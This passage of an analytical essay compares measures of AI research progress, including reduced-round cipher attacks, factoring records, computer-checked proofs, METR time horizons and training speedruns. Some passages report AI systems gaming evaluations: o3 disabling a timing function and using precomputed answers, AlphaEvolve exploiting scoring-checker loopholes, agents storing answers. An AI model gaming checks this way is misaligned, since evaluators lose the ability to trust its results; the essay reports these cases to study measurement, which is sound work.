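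Factoring records have three advantages over theoretical attacks on ciphers. First, they are trivial to check. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors, which anyone can multiply. Second, a model could not have recalled the factors, because nobody had published them. Third, the computation has already been done, so there is no dispute over estimates of how much computation the attack needs.

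The bits in a factoring record measure the length of the number, whereas the bits used for ciphers measure attack cost. An extra bit of length adds very little work. *Is RSA broken?* uses the standard formula for the number field sieve, the best known method for numbers of this size. By that formula, going from 829 to 896 bits multiplies the work by about seven, which adds 2.7 bits of attack cost. The July 2026 attack on AES saved eight to ten bits of attack cost, but unlike a factoring record, that result did not require anyone to run the computation.

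Factoring records are much better calibrated than round counts, because a formula predicts how much more work a larger number should take, and nobody can make a comparable prediction for the eighth round of AES-128. The formula predicts that RSA-896 should take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. *Is RSA broken?* lists 13.5 years of work on a single graphics processor (GPU) for RSA-260 and about 30 for RSA-896, a factor of 2.2. Relative to RSA-896, the formula predicts 2.4 times the work for the next challenge number, at 928 bits, 30 times for a 1024-bit number and 35 billion times for a 2048-bit number.

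The steps are predictable because people reach them with the same method. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a summary of Lu's own account, kjfriedo stresses that the factorisation used no new algorithm. Cognition's Devin agents helped write and tune GPU code, choose parameters and organise the computation. It took about 4,900 GPU-days and would have cost around $414,000. Lu estimated that sieving, the most expensive stage, had become about ten times cheaper. Weis's project was similar. According to technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, Claude adapted the same open-source program to GPUs and ran it for ten days on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs. Weis said that this did not meaningfully speed up the algorithm itself.

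It is hard to say how much of the tenfold saving came from the agents and how much from the hardware. The 829-bit record had used about 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Older records show how much difference hardware can make. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* describes factoring the 512-bit RSA-155, first factored in 1999, in about 700 GPU-hours, even though the program uses an older method than the number field sieve. At the price per GPU-hour implied by Lu's figures, the job would cost around $2,500.

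The six-year gap before September 2026 doesn't show that the next step was hard, either. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, said that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation and was "certainly feasible". People may not have wanted to spend the money. The article also shows how hard it is to tell from a pair of factors who found them. It reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but Lu's account of the agents' work appeared six days after the factors did.

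People can inflate a factoring record by choosing the number themselves, since some large numbers are easy to factor. In their timeline of quantum factoring, Gutmann and Neuhaus (*Quantum Woof*, 2025) report that Shor's algorithm, the quantum method that would threaten RSA, factored 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, and that an attempt at 35 failed in 2019. Yet people claimed to have factored a 6,000-digit number in 2020 and 4096-bit numbers in 2025. A fixed list of challenge numbers prevents people from picking easy ones, much as naming the cipher, setting and round count in advance does for cryptanalysis.

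The record also doesn't reflect progress that nobody has used to factor a larger number. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor these keys and cut the cost of forging signatures with them, but the record stayed at 896 bits.

A theoretical result from October is a more extreme case. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an algorithm can factor N without random choices in time that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The best previous proven bound for such algorithms grew roughly as the fifth root of N. However, the number field sieve's running time is already expected to grow more slowly than any fixed power of N, although nobody has proved it. The theorem greatly improves what mathematicians can guarantee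 about factoring, but it gives no reason to expect a new factoring record.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to measure algorithmic improvement directly. Its *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* requires a program that beats the best known methods by more than good engineering alone is likely to explain. The problem remains unsolved. The large margin removes most of the credit for fast code, but it also removes the small steps that make factoring records attractive. Epoch AI warns that the test could reject a notable improvement.

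Conversions between RSA and cipher key lengths are meant for choosing keys, and they are too rough for comparing discoveries in factoring with discoveries about ciphers. *New RSA number factored* equates an 862-bit RSA key with a 74-bit cipher key, and *Is RSA broken?* equates an 896-bit RSA key with a cipher key of about 76 bits. But if factoring RSA-896 had taken as much work as 2^76 encryptions, each GPU in Weis's project would have had to do about 80 trillion encryptions a second, far more than any GPU can manage.

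The round count's main advantage over the factoring record as a measure of research ability is that reaching a new round usually takes a new idea, whereas a team with enough money can extend the factoring record using existing methods. This advantage probably outweighs the uneven steps between rounds.

### Open problems and computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has produced stronger evidence of discovery than either ciphers or factoring. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have recalled it from earlier work,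 because generations of mathematicians had tried to find a proof without success.

Mathematics has no unit for measuring progress. Proof length is unreliable, since the first version of Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines and a version posted five days later ran to 76,000. For the Riemann hypothesis, one available scale was the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the critical line. Anthropic reports that an unreleased research version of Claude raised this share from 41.6% to 67.2%, and the full proof then raised it to 100%. On this scale, the full proof represents only 1.3 times as much progress as the partial result before it, which understates the importance of solving such a famous problem.

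Another measure is the number of problems solved, but problems differ too much for a count to be a good measure. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it made at least some progress on roughly 9%. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. People must check the other 400 or so. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a sign error, and one day is too short to find most mistakes.

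Counting works better when somebody chooses the problems beforehand. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists 652 that are unsolved, picked 68 that he considered both difficult and interesting. AI systems had already solved many Erdős problems, but Bloom writes that many of those were obscure and could be solved by straightforward modifications of known techniques. Solving such a problem is comparable to attacking a neglected cipher.

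A model solves a FrontierMath Erdős problem by proving or disproving the statement in Lean, with one attempt, 72 hours and a budget of $300. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) in the first results, while four other models solved none. The benchmark can therefore measure a lot of further improvement, but these results cannot rank the four models that scored zero.

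Epoch AI also made attempts outside the benchmark's rules, with larger budgets, and published the failures. GPT-6 Astra solved five problems at least once. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Had Epoch AI published only the successes, it could truthfully have quoted just the lower figures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." His complaint applies equally to the AES and HAWK attacks.

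Lean prevents most ways of cheating. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a submission could prove a theorem that merely resembles the problem, redefine a term to make the statement trivial, or assume the result as an axiom. Their checker, which Lean's developers maintain, requires exactly the original statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof in isolation. People still have to check that the original statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, an earlier AI system worked on an Erdős problem that used the word "density" without giving it a single exact meaning. The system disproved one reading of the problem and proved another, and a third remains open.

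Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution of an Erdős problem about distances between points was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated. A low score on the Erdős benchmark may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability, just as scores on *CryptanalysisBench* understate cryptanalytic ability because of its two-hour limit.

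The alternative is human judgement. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 experts refereed 39 submissions from four AI systems on ten problems. The referees could consider novelty and exposition as well as correctness, but they would have to repeat the work for each new system.

Attacks measured by round count are easier to compare than mathematical results but harder to verify. One attack on seven-round AES can be nine bits faster than another, but there is no similar unit for comparing two theorems. A Lean proof can settle a claim about a computation that nobody could ever run. The record attacks on AES need such proofs but do not have them. A model can also get credit for a negative answer to an Erdős problem, but it gets none for correctly concluding that a reduced-round cipher is secure, which nobody knows how to prove.

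### Record constructions

In some mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object, such as an arrangement of spheres or a shorter procedure for multiplying matrices, rather than a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searches for such objects. A language model proposes changes to a program, a second program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. The system also arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, beating the record of 592.

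These results have a human record to compare against, a numerical score, and a quick way to check them, so they have much in common with a practical attack on a cipher. The unit is undisputed within one problem, but one multiplication in one problem and one sphere in another are even harder to compare than a round of AES and a round of Katan.

The numbers may not track difficulty within a problem, either. One problem is to determine how much faster the set of sums of a finite set of integers can grow than its set of differences. An exponent measures this growth, and mathematicians had known since 1969 that it could not exceed 2. For more than 50 years the best constructions barely exceeded 1.1. In July 2026, Tencent announced that its research agent had helped find a construction showing that the best possible exponent is exactly 2. Nothing in the earlier decades of small gains indicated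 that this was coming. Since nobody can improve on the result, the problem can no longer be used to measure later systems.

Other constructions allow no partial credit. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in a table with 668 rows almost instantly, but a table that fails on one pair is not a Hadamard matrix. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of 50 open problems with an automatic checker for each, marked the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of this size as solved by AI in August. The label is provisional because the announcement credited three people as well as Claude.

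The collection's change log shows that maintaining it still requires judgement, even though a computer checks the solutions. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also removed a hypergraph problem that, in hindsight, was not notable enough. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* had announced the solution to that problem four months earlier as the collection's first success. If Epoch AI removed every problem that turned out to be easy, the collection would consistently understate AI's ability.

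Attribution was also difficult. After a co-author of another solution said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI reasoning, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. A month later it introduced the label "human + AI" for such cases and advised people who need a yes-or-no answer to count them as AI solutions. A count of AI successes could therefore rise because of a change in labeling policy. Prompt logs, like those for the AES attack, make these decisions easier, but someone still has to make them.

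Models can also exploit the checkers. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner describe AlphaEvolve finding loopholes where a scoring program tested a condition only approximately. HorizonMath, another collection, accepts some formulas if they match a known number to many digits. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, it has to use a language model to reject answers that simply contain the number. *CryptanalysisBench* is harder to cheat in this way.

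Some problems used to measure discovery may also have no solution. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems in Epoch AI's collection have no solution of the required form. Reduced-round ciphers have a slight advantage at low round counts, where published attacks guarantee that a solution exists, but no advantage at high round counts.

### Time horizons and training speed

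All the measures so far concern discoveries outside AI. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task a model can complete, which is closer to the work of AI companies. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI engineering, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

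METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which are easier to understand than rounds, and its method includes a comparison with humans. But the tasks have known solutions, so a long horizon is evidence of competence at engineering, not of discovery. The tasks can also become too easy to measure better models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model had nearly saturated the tasks. With so wide an interval, a better model might get almost the same result. Replacing long tasks is expensive because somebody has to pay experts to do each one, while adding a round to a weakened cipher takes almost no work.

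Cheating has been a serious problem for time horizons. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one case, when asked to make a program faster, the model found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and disabled the function that measured the time. Such cheating is harder to prevent in a speed test, which has to run the model's own code, than in cryptanalysis, where testers can keep a cipher's key out of the model's reach.

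Speed records for training a small language model come closer to measuring discovery. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train one to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three minutes a year later, a speedup of more than 15 times, or nearly four bits. Many of the gains came from changes to the model or the training method. Fixing the hardware removes a large part of what makes factoring records hard to interpret.

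Training results vary by chance, so a competitor could repeat a run until one happened to reach the target. The contest therefore requires enough runs to show that the method reaches the target on average. It also forbids changes to the data. These rules resemble the repeated games in *CryptanalysisBench*, and anyone with the right GPUs can apply them within minutes.

Recall is a bigger problem, because competitors publish the code for every record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave models one record and asked them to reproduce the next improvement, for 19 improvements in turn. The models of the time struggled even with detailed hints. Newer models may have been trained on the published code, so only a new record would now be good evidence of discovery. The contest is also running out of room for improvement. Each second saved from a three-minute run is a larger share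 of the remaining time, and at some point the gains will come from removing small delays.

Tests of low-level GPU code also have a natural limit, which can help catch cheating. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tested a team of agents on 235 problems that ask for faster versions of calculations used in AI models. The scoring system rejects any result faster than the theoretical limit of the hardware. This catches an agent that stores the answers instead of calculating them, but only if its measured speed exceeds that limit. Slower cheating has to be caught in some other way. Cryptanalysis has no equivalent limit to check against, because nobody knows the minimum resources needed to attack a given number of rounds.

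These measures are more relevant than the round count to how soon AI could speed up its own development. A faster training method is itself a contribution to AI research, while an improved attack on AES at best shows abilities that might transfer to AI research. The round count's advantages are a longer human record and, for famous ciphers, much better evidence that experts had already looked for the easy improvements.

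### Risk of misuse

A public score encourages people to raise it. This is harmless in most of mathematics but riskier in cryptography, because every advance in factoring threatens anyone still using keys of the size it makes breakable. According to technews, Weis argues that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large collections of GPUs, though the factoring records leave 2048-bit keys out of reach.

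Reduced-round attacks are safer to publish because the remaining rounds still protect users. An attack on eight of the ten rounds of AES-128 would be a warning, but it would leave a margin of two rounds. This protection does not extend to schemes such as HAWK, which have no rounds, or to benchmark tasks that use full-strength schemes. A model able to lower the margin of a major cipher could presumably also find practical flaws in less studied ones.

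The risk also makes the public record less reliable, because a company might hold back its most serious results. In late November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly had "bombshells" relevant to cryptanalysis. Newsroom America reports that this became a rumour that AI had made factoring easy. *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the paper Anthropic released on 30 November concerned theoretical attacks on post-quantum algorithms and left RSA intact. A panel of 21 cryptographers now assesses such findings and tries to calm false alarms. For a few days, though, outsiders who relied on published records could not tell how far behind they were.

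Time horizons and training speed carry a different risk from cryptanalysis. A faster way to train a small model may help a company build stronger AI sooner, but nobody can use it to break into a bank.

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. "Round count" includes the bits an attack saves at a fixed number of rounds.

| Criterion | Round count | Factoring records | Computer-checked proofs | Record constructions | Time horizons | Training speed records |
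|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checking | Practical attacks only | Yes, by one multiplication | Yes, once people have checked the statement | Usually, but checkers have had loopholes | Mostly, but models have cheated | Yes, with repeated runs |
| Graded progress | Yes, in uneven steps | Yes, in predictable steps | No common unit | Often, with a new unit for each problem | Yes, in hours | Yes, in seconds |
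| Human record | Decades long for famous ciphers | Decades long, with gaps that may reflect money | Long for famous problems | Long for some problems | Experts timed on each task | Since 2024 |
| Resistance to recall | Strong beyond the record, weak below it | Strong | Strong until someone publishes a solution | Strong beyond the record | Weak for public tasks | Strong only for new records |
| Room at the top | Three rounds for AES-128, perhaps unreachable | Enormous | Enormous | Varies; some problems are finished | Little on METR's early 2026 tasks | Shrinking |
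| Closeness to AI research | Low | Low, apart from GPU engineering | Low | Low, unless the target is AI software | High | High |
| Risk of misuse | Moderate, with spare rounds as a warning | High for short keys | Usually low | Usually low | Indirect, through faster AI development | Indirect, through faster AI development |

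## What a rising round count would and would not show

If an AI system found a sound attack on eight rounds of AES-128 next year, the margin would fall to 20%, its first change since 2000. The attack alone would not show that the full cipher was in danger, that an attack on nine rounds would soon follow, or that AI had become good at research in general. Many people would draw these conclusions, but each needs different evidence.

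### From reduced rounds to full ciphers

Three days after Anthropic announced its July results, Aumasson wrote that he was confident language models would not break any symmetric cipher or hash function in wide use today. When a friend asked, he said he was not worried about the hash function BLAKE3.

The round count could rise without contradicting Aumasson's forecast. In *Too Much Crypto*, he recommended a reduced number of rounds for each algorithm, and he strongly expected that the reduced versions would never become even Wounded, his grade for a cipher whose best attack might soon become practical. He chose nine rounds for AES-128, eight for ChaCha, ten for SHA-3, and seven or eight for BLAKE2, depending on the version. He now predicts that language models will not disprove those choices. An attack on eight rounds of AES-128 in 2^120 time would be a major result but consistent with his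 forecast, while an attack on nine rounds in 2^100 time would contradict it.

The forecast is based on the idea that every sound design has a number of rounds beyond which more rounds add no meaningful security. Nobody knows how to calculate that number. If it is eight for AES-128, even a much better attacker would never find a useful attack on the full cipher.

Aumasson is optimistic mainly because designers of symmetric ciphers try to leave no mathematical structure for an attacker to use. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs (an operation that compares two strings bit by bit). Patterns that are simple under addition become complicated under XOR, and vice versa. He quotes Matthew Green, who compares cipher design to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement, and doubts that many more hours of raw intelligence will untangle the result. HAWK, by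 contrast, relied on a clean mathematical problem, and Anthropic's model broke HAWK's security claim by finding a symmetry in that problem.

This argument fits BLAKE3 better than AES. The July attack exploited algebraic structure in the AES substitution table. It gained at most ten bits and no rounds, so it hardly refutes Aumasson, but it does show that even the most studied block cipher still had some structure to exploit.

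He also regards nearly all attacks on symmetric schemes as forms of differential cryptanalysis. Researchers have studied these attacks so thoroughly that he thinks models are unlikely to find a new class of attack. The AES result is consistent with this, since it refined a family of attacks from 2008. Anthropic's LEA attack, which saved about 45 bits, might be an exception, but the July announcement gave too little detail to tell.

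A weaker reason is that cryptanalysis is partly experimental. Cryptanalysts often discover a statistical bias by running tests, without understanding its cause, and then infer smaller biases that they cannot measure. Aumasson thinks the need to design and interpret such experiments makes the task harder for a language model, though he doesn't claim that models can't do it. But Anthropic's model tested its hypotheses with experiments in the AES project and could run them day and night, so this part of the work seems, if anything, to favour machines.

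Aumasson points out that cryptanalysts have never found a practical break of DES or the Soviet cipher GOST, both designed in the 1970s. He also mentions an attack on the full version of MISTY1, a cipher in an international standard, but it is impractical because it takes 2^70 operations and requires encrypting every possible 64-bit block. Researchers did produce a collision for the hash function SHA-1 in 2017, by refining a 2005 attack. It took about as much computation as had been estimated 12 years earlier. So established designs are sometimes broken, and for SHA-1 most of the theoretical progress came at once rather than round by round.

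Anthropic warns against assuming that models will level off at their July ability. It says that in one year they went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws experts had missed for years. Fluri and colleagues think AI cryptanalysis may soon match the published state of the art and exceed it in places.

These views conflict with Aumasson's less than they seem to. Anthropic's warning is about the attacker's ability, while Aumasson's forecast is mostly about the cipher's strength, and even a better attacker cannot find an attack that doesn't exist. Anthropic also worries most about the many ciphers that have received little scrutiny, whereas his forecast covers only established ones. Matching the published attacks on AES-128 would reach only seven rounds and leave the full cipher intact.

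It is still disputed how much of the unbroken margin comes from the cipher's strength and how much from the limits of the people who have attacked it. Aumasson concedes that nobody can prove attacks won't get much better, because the security of these ciphers does not rest on a well-understood hard problem. His case for AES is still the stronger one, since 26 years of work and at least one capable model have produced no attack that reaches an eighth round. His argument gives little reassurance about ciphers that have been studied much less.

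The benchmark results give little reason to extrapolate from reduced to full versions either. Fluri and colleagues report that when models genuinely broke a weakened scheme, they mostly used textbook methods that exploited the weakening. The researchers therefore did not expect the attacks to work on the full scheme.

### From past scores to future ones

The designers of AES could attack six rounds in 1998, and other researchers reached seven in 2000. The record was still seven in 2026, although a straight line through the 1998 and 2000 results would have reached ten in 2006.

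Experts have also guessed wrong. In October 2000, Schneier predicted that within five years somebody would find an academic attack on the new AES, meaning one that beats exhaustive search but is useless for reading messages. Aumasson, who quotes the prediction, says it did not come true. The biclique attack came 11 years after the prediction, and most cryptographers do not count it.

A trend line makes sense only if equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI measures generally lack such a scale, unlike temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in heat. METR's time horizons also lack one, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours.

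The problem is worse for round counts because they don't show progress toward the next round until an attack beats exhaustive search. In a hypothetical example, four successive AI systems work on eight rounds of AES-128. The figures are invented, but they start from the published time for eight rounds of AES-256.

| System | Time for eight rounds | Improvement | Rounds reached |
|---|---|---|---|
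| First | 2^156 | – | 7 |
| Second | 2^138 | 18 bits | 7 |
| Third | 2^129 | 9 bits | 7 |
| Fourth | 2^123 | 6 bits | 8 |

A graph of the round count would show no progress for three generations and then what looks like a historic breakthrough, while a graph of attack times for the same events would show progress slowing to a third of its earlier pace. The two graphs suggest opposite forecasts. Outsiders would probably see only the graph of rounds, because a method slower than exhaustive search doesn't count as an attack and few researchers would publish it.

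The forecast for the ninth round depends heavily on which graph one uses. On AES-256, the ninth round adds about 41 bits to the attack time. If it did the same here, the fourth system would need 2^164 time, 36 bits more than exhaustive search. If each new generation kept cutting the attack time by six bits, reaching a ninth round would take at least six more generations.

Real records can diverge almost as much. According to published figures, the exponent of the attack time for seven-round ChaCha fell about twelve times as fast after 2019 as before, while the highest number of rounds attacked rose only from seven to 7.5.

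The benchmark has a similar problem, because Tier 1 has only 49 schemes and scores there must soon level off even if models improve faster than ever. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the number of schemes broken rose by 17% in Tier 1, from 36 to 42, and by 65% in Tier 2, from 37 to 61.

The maximum score on Tier 1 is known, but Fluri and colleagues write that nobody can ever be confident that Tier 2 is saturated, because some of its schemes may have no practical attack. A flat Tier 2 score could therefore mean that models have stopped improving, or that they have already found every practical attack that exists.

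A failed search is informative only if one knows how good the searcher is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a practical attack on a certain weakened cipher exists, and a model looks for one without success. If the model finds such attacks 80% of the time when they exist, the chance that this one exists drops to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If it finds them only 10% of the time, the chance barely changes, to 47%. Testers could estimate the success rate from schemes with known attacks, but a model may remember those attacks, which would inflate the estimate. Unpublished attacks would give a more reliable estimate, if cryptographers were willing to withhold some for testing.

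Companies may also withhold results, which would bias the trend. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, shared advance copies of its findings with the US government and industry partners, and published in late July. A delay of weeks hardly matters on a graph that covers decades. But Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate consequences for systems in use, and said the answer would require input from academia, government and industry.

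Reduced-round attacks harm nobody, so companies have good reason to publish them. They would be most likely to withhold an attack on a full cipher that people rely on. The public round count for a ten-round cipher could then stay at eight after a company had privately broken all ten, and forecasters would miss the result they most wanted to predict. Safeguards that make public models refuse cryptanalysis would also keep outsiders' benchmark scores from rising, even as the models improved.

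### From cryptanalysis to other research

The AES project involved much of what researchers do in any field. The model read the literature, proposed ideas, tested them, discarded most and refined the one that worked. At least some of that ability probably carries over to other subjects.

However, cryptanalysis is an unusually favourable field for AI. Developers have improved models at programming and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction. A computer can check whether a practical attack on a cipher works, which makes such attacks easy both to measure and to train on. A rising round count may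 therefore reflect early, fast progress in this field that has not yet reached others.

Epoch AI found signs of this when it looked for an acceleration in AI progress. The three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check might not show the same speedup.

The most direct evidence about AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's work and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were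 nearer 1.3 or 3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". But an Anthropic model had found its AES attack almost autonomously months earlier. This is good evidence that success in cryptanalysis can come well before comparable success in AI research, though the comparison isn't exact, since METR might not consider a gain of eight to ten bits on a reduced-round cipher highly significant either.

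METR tested judgement more directly in a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models showed some progress. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

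Ordinary work inside AI companies seems to fall between a benchmark and an open-ended question. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times those Google reported. The extrapolation may be partly at fault, but gaps that large are a reason not to use any tidy score to predict performance in everyday research.

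### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, a skill that cryptanalysis benchmarks mostly leave out. The researchers scored the proposals individually, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

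The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The model therefore matched the preference on about 55 of the 92 pairs, where guessing would average 46. A guesser would match at least 55 about 4% of the time, and if ten models all guessed, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would. So even the best model may not have shown any judgement on this test.

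Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of chance, and each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the models are difficult to rank. Still, if a general research ability were driving progress on both ciphers and proposals, the strongest agents should do clearly better than guessing.

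The test has weaknesses as a measure of judgement. Its answers are the researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points for disagreeing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Developers may be able to correct this specific bias, and the team thinks future models could close the gap with humans.

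Comparing *TASTE* directly with cryptanalysis would require running the same models on both tests. That comparison is missing because the top scorer on *TASTE* is one of the two models whose safeguards blocked *CryptanalysisBench*. Testers would also have to compare models of similar age, because almost every AI score has risen over time and two scores can rise together without measuring the same ability.

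### How much of AI research is well specified

Poor judgement matters less if most AI research consists of tasks with clear goals. Researchers often want to make a program faster, reduce a model's error rate or get the same result with less computation, and they can measure whether they succeeded. Even some safety research has measurable goals. Anthropic reports that AI agents found ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

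How much this could speed up research depends on the share of the work that AI can take over. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. If half the work is well specified and AI does it ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. If the share is 80%, the limit is a factor of five. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to programming and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

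On this view, a rising round count would be evidence about AI research, but only about the share s. A model could become superb at cryptanalysis while human judgement remained the constraint on everything else. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The formula may also be too pessimistic, because quick testing can partly replace judgement. A researcher who can try 50 ideas in a day doesn't need to know in advance which one is best. Olejnik's search for flaws in cryptographic schemes works this way. The same approach should suit AI research wherever a small experiment gives a reliable result. It is much less useful for the questions Baig and colleagues have in mind, such as what risks future AI systems will pose, because nobody can yet run experiments on those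 systems.
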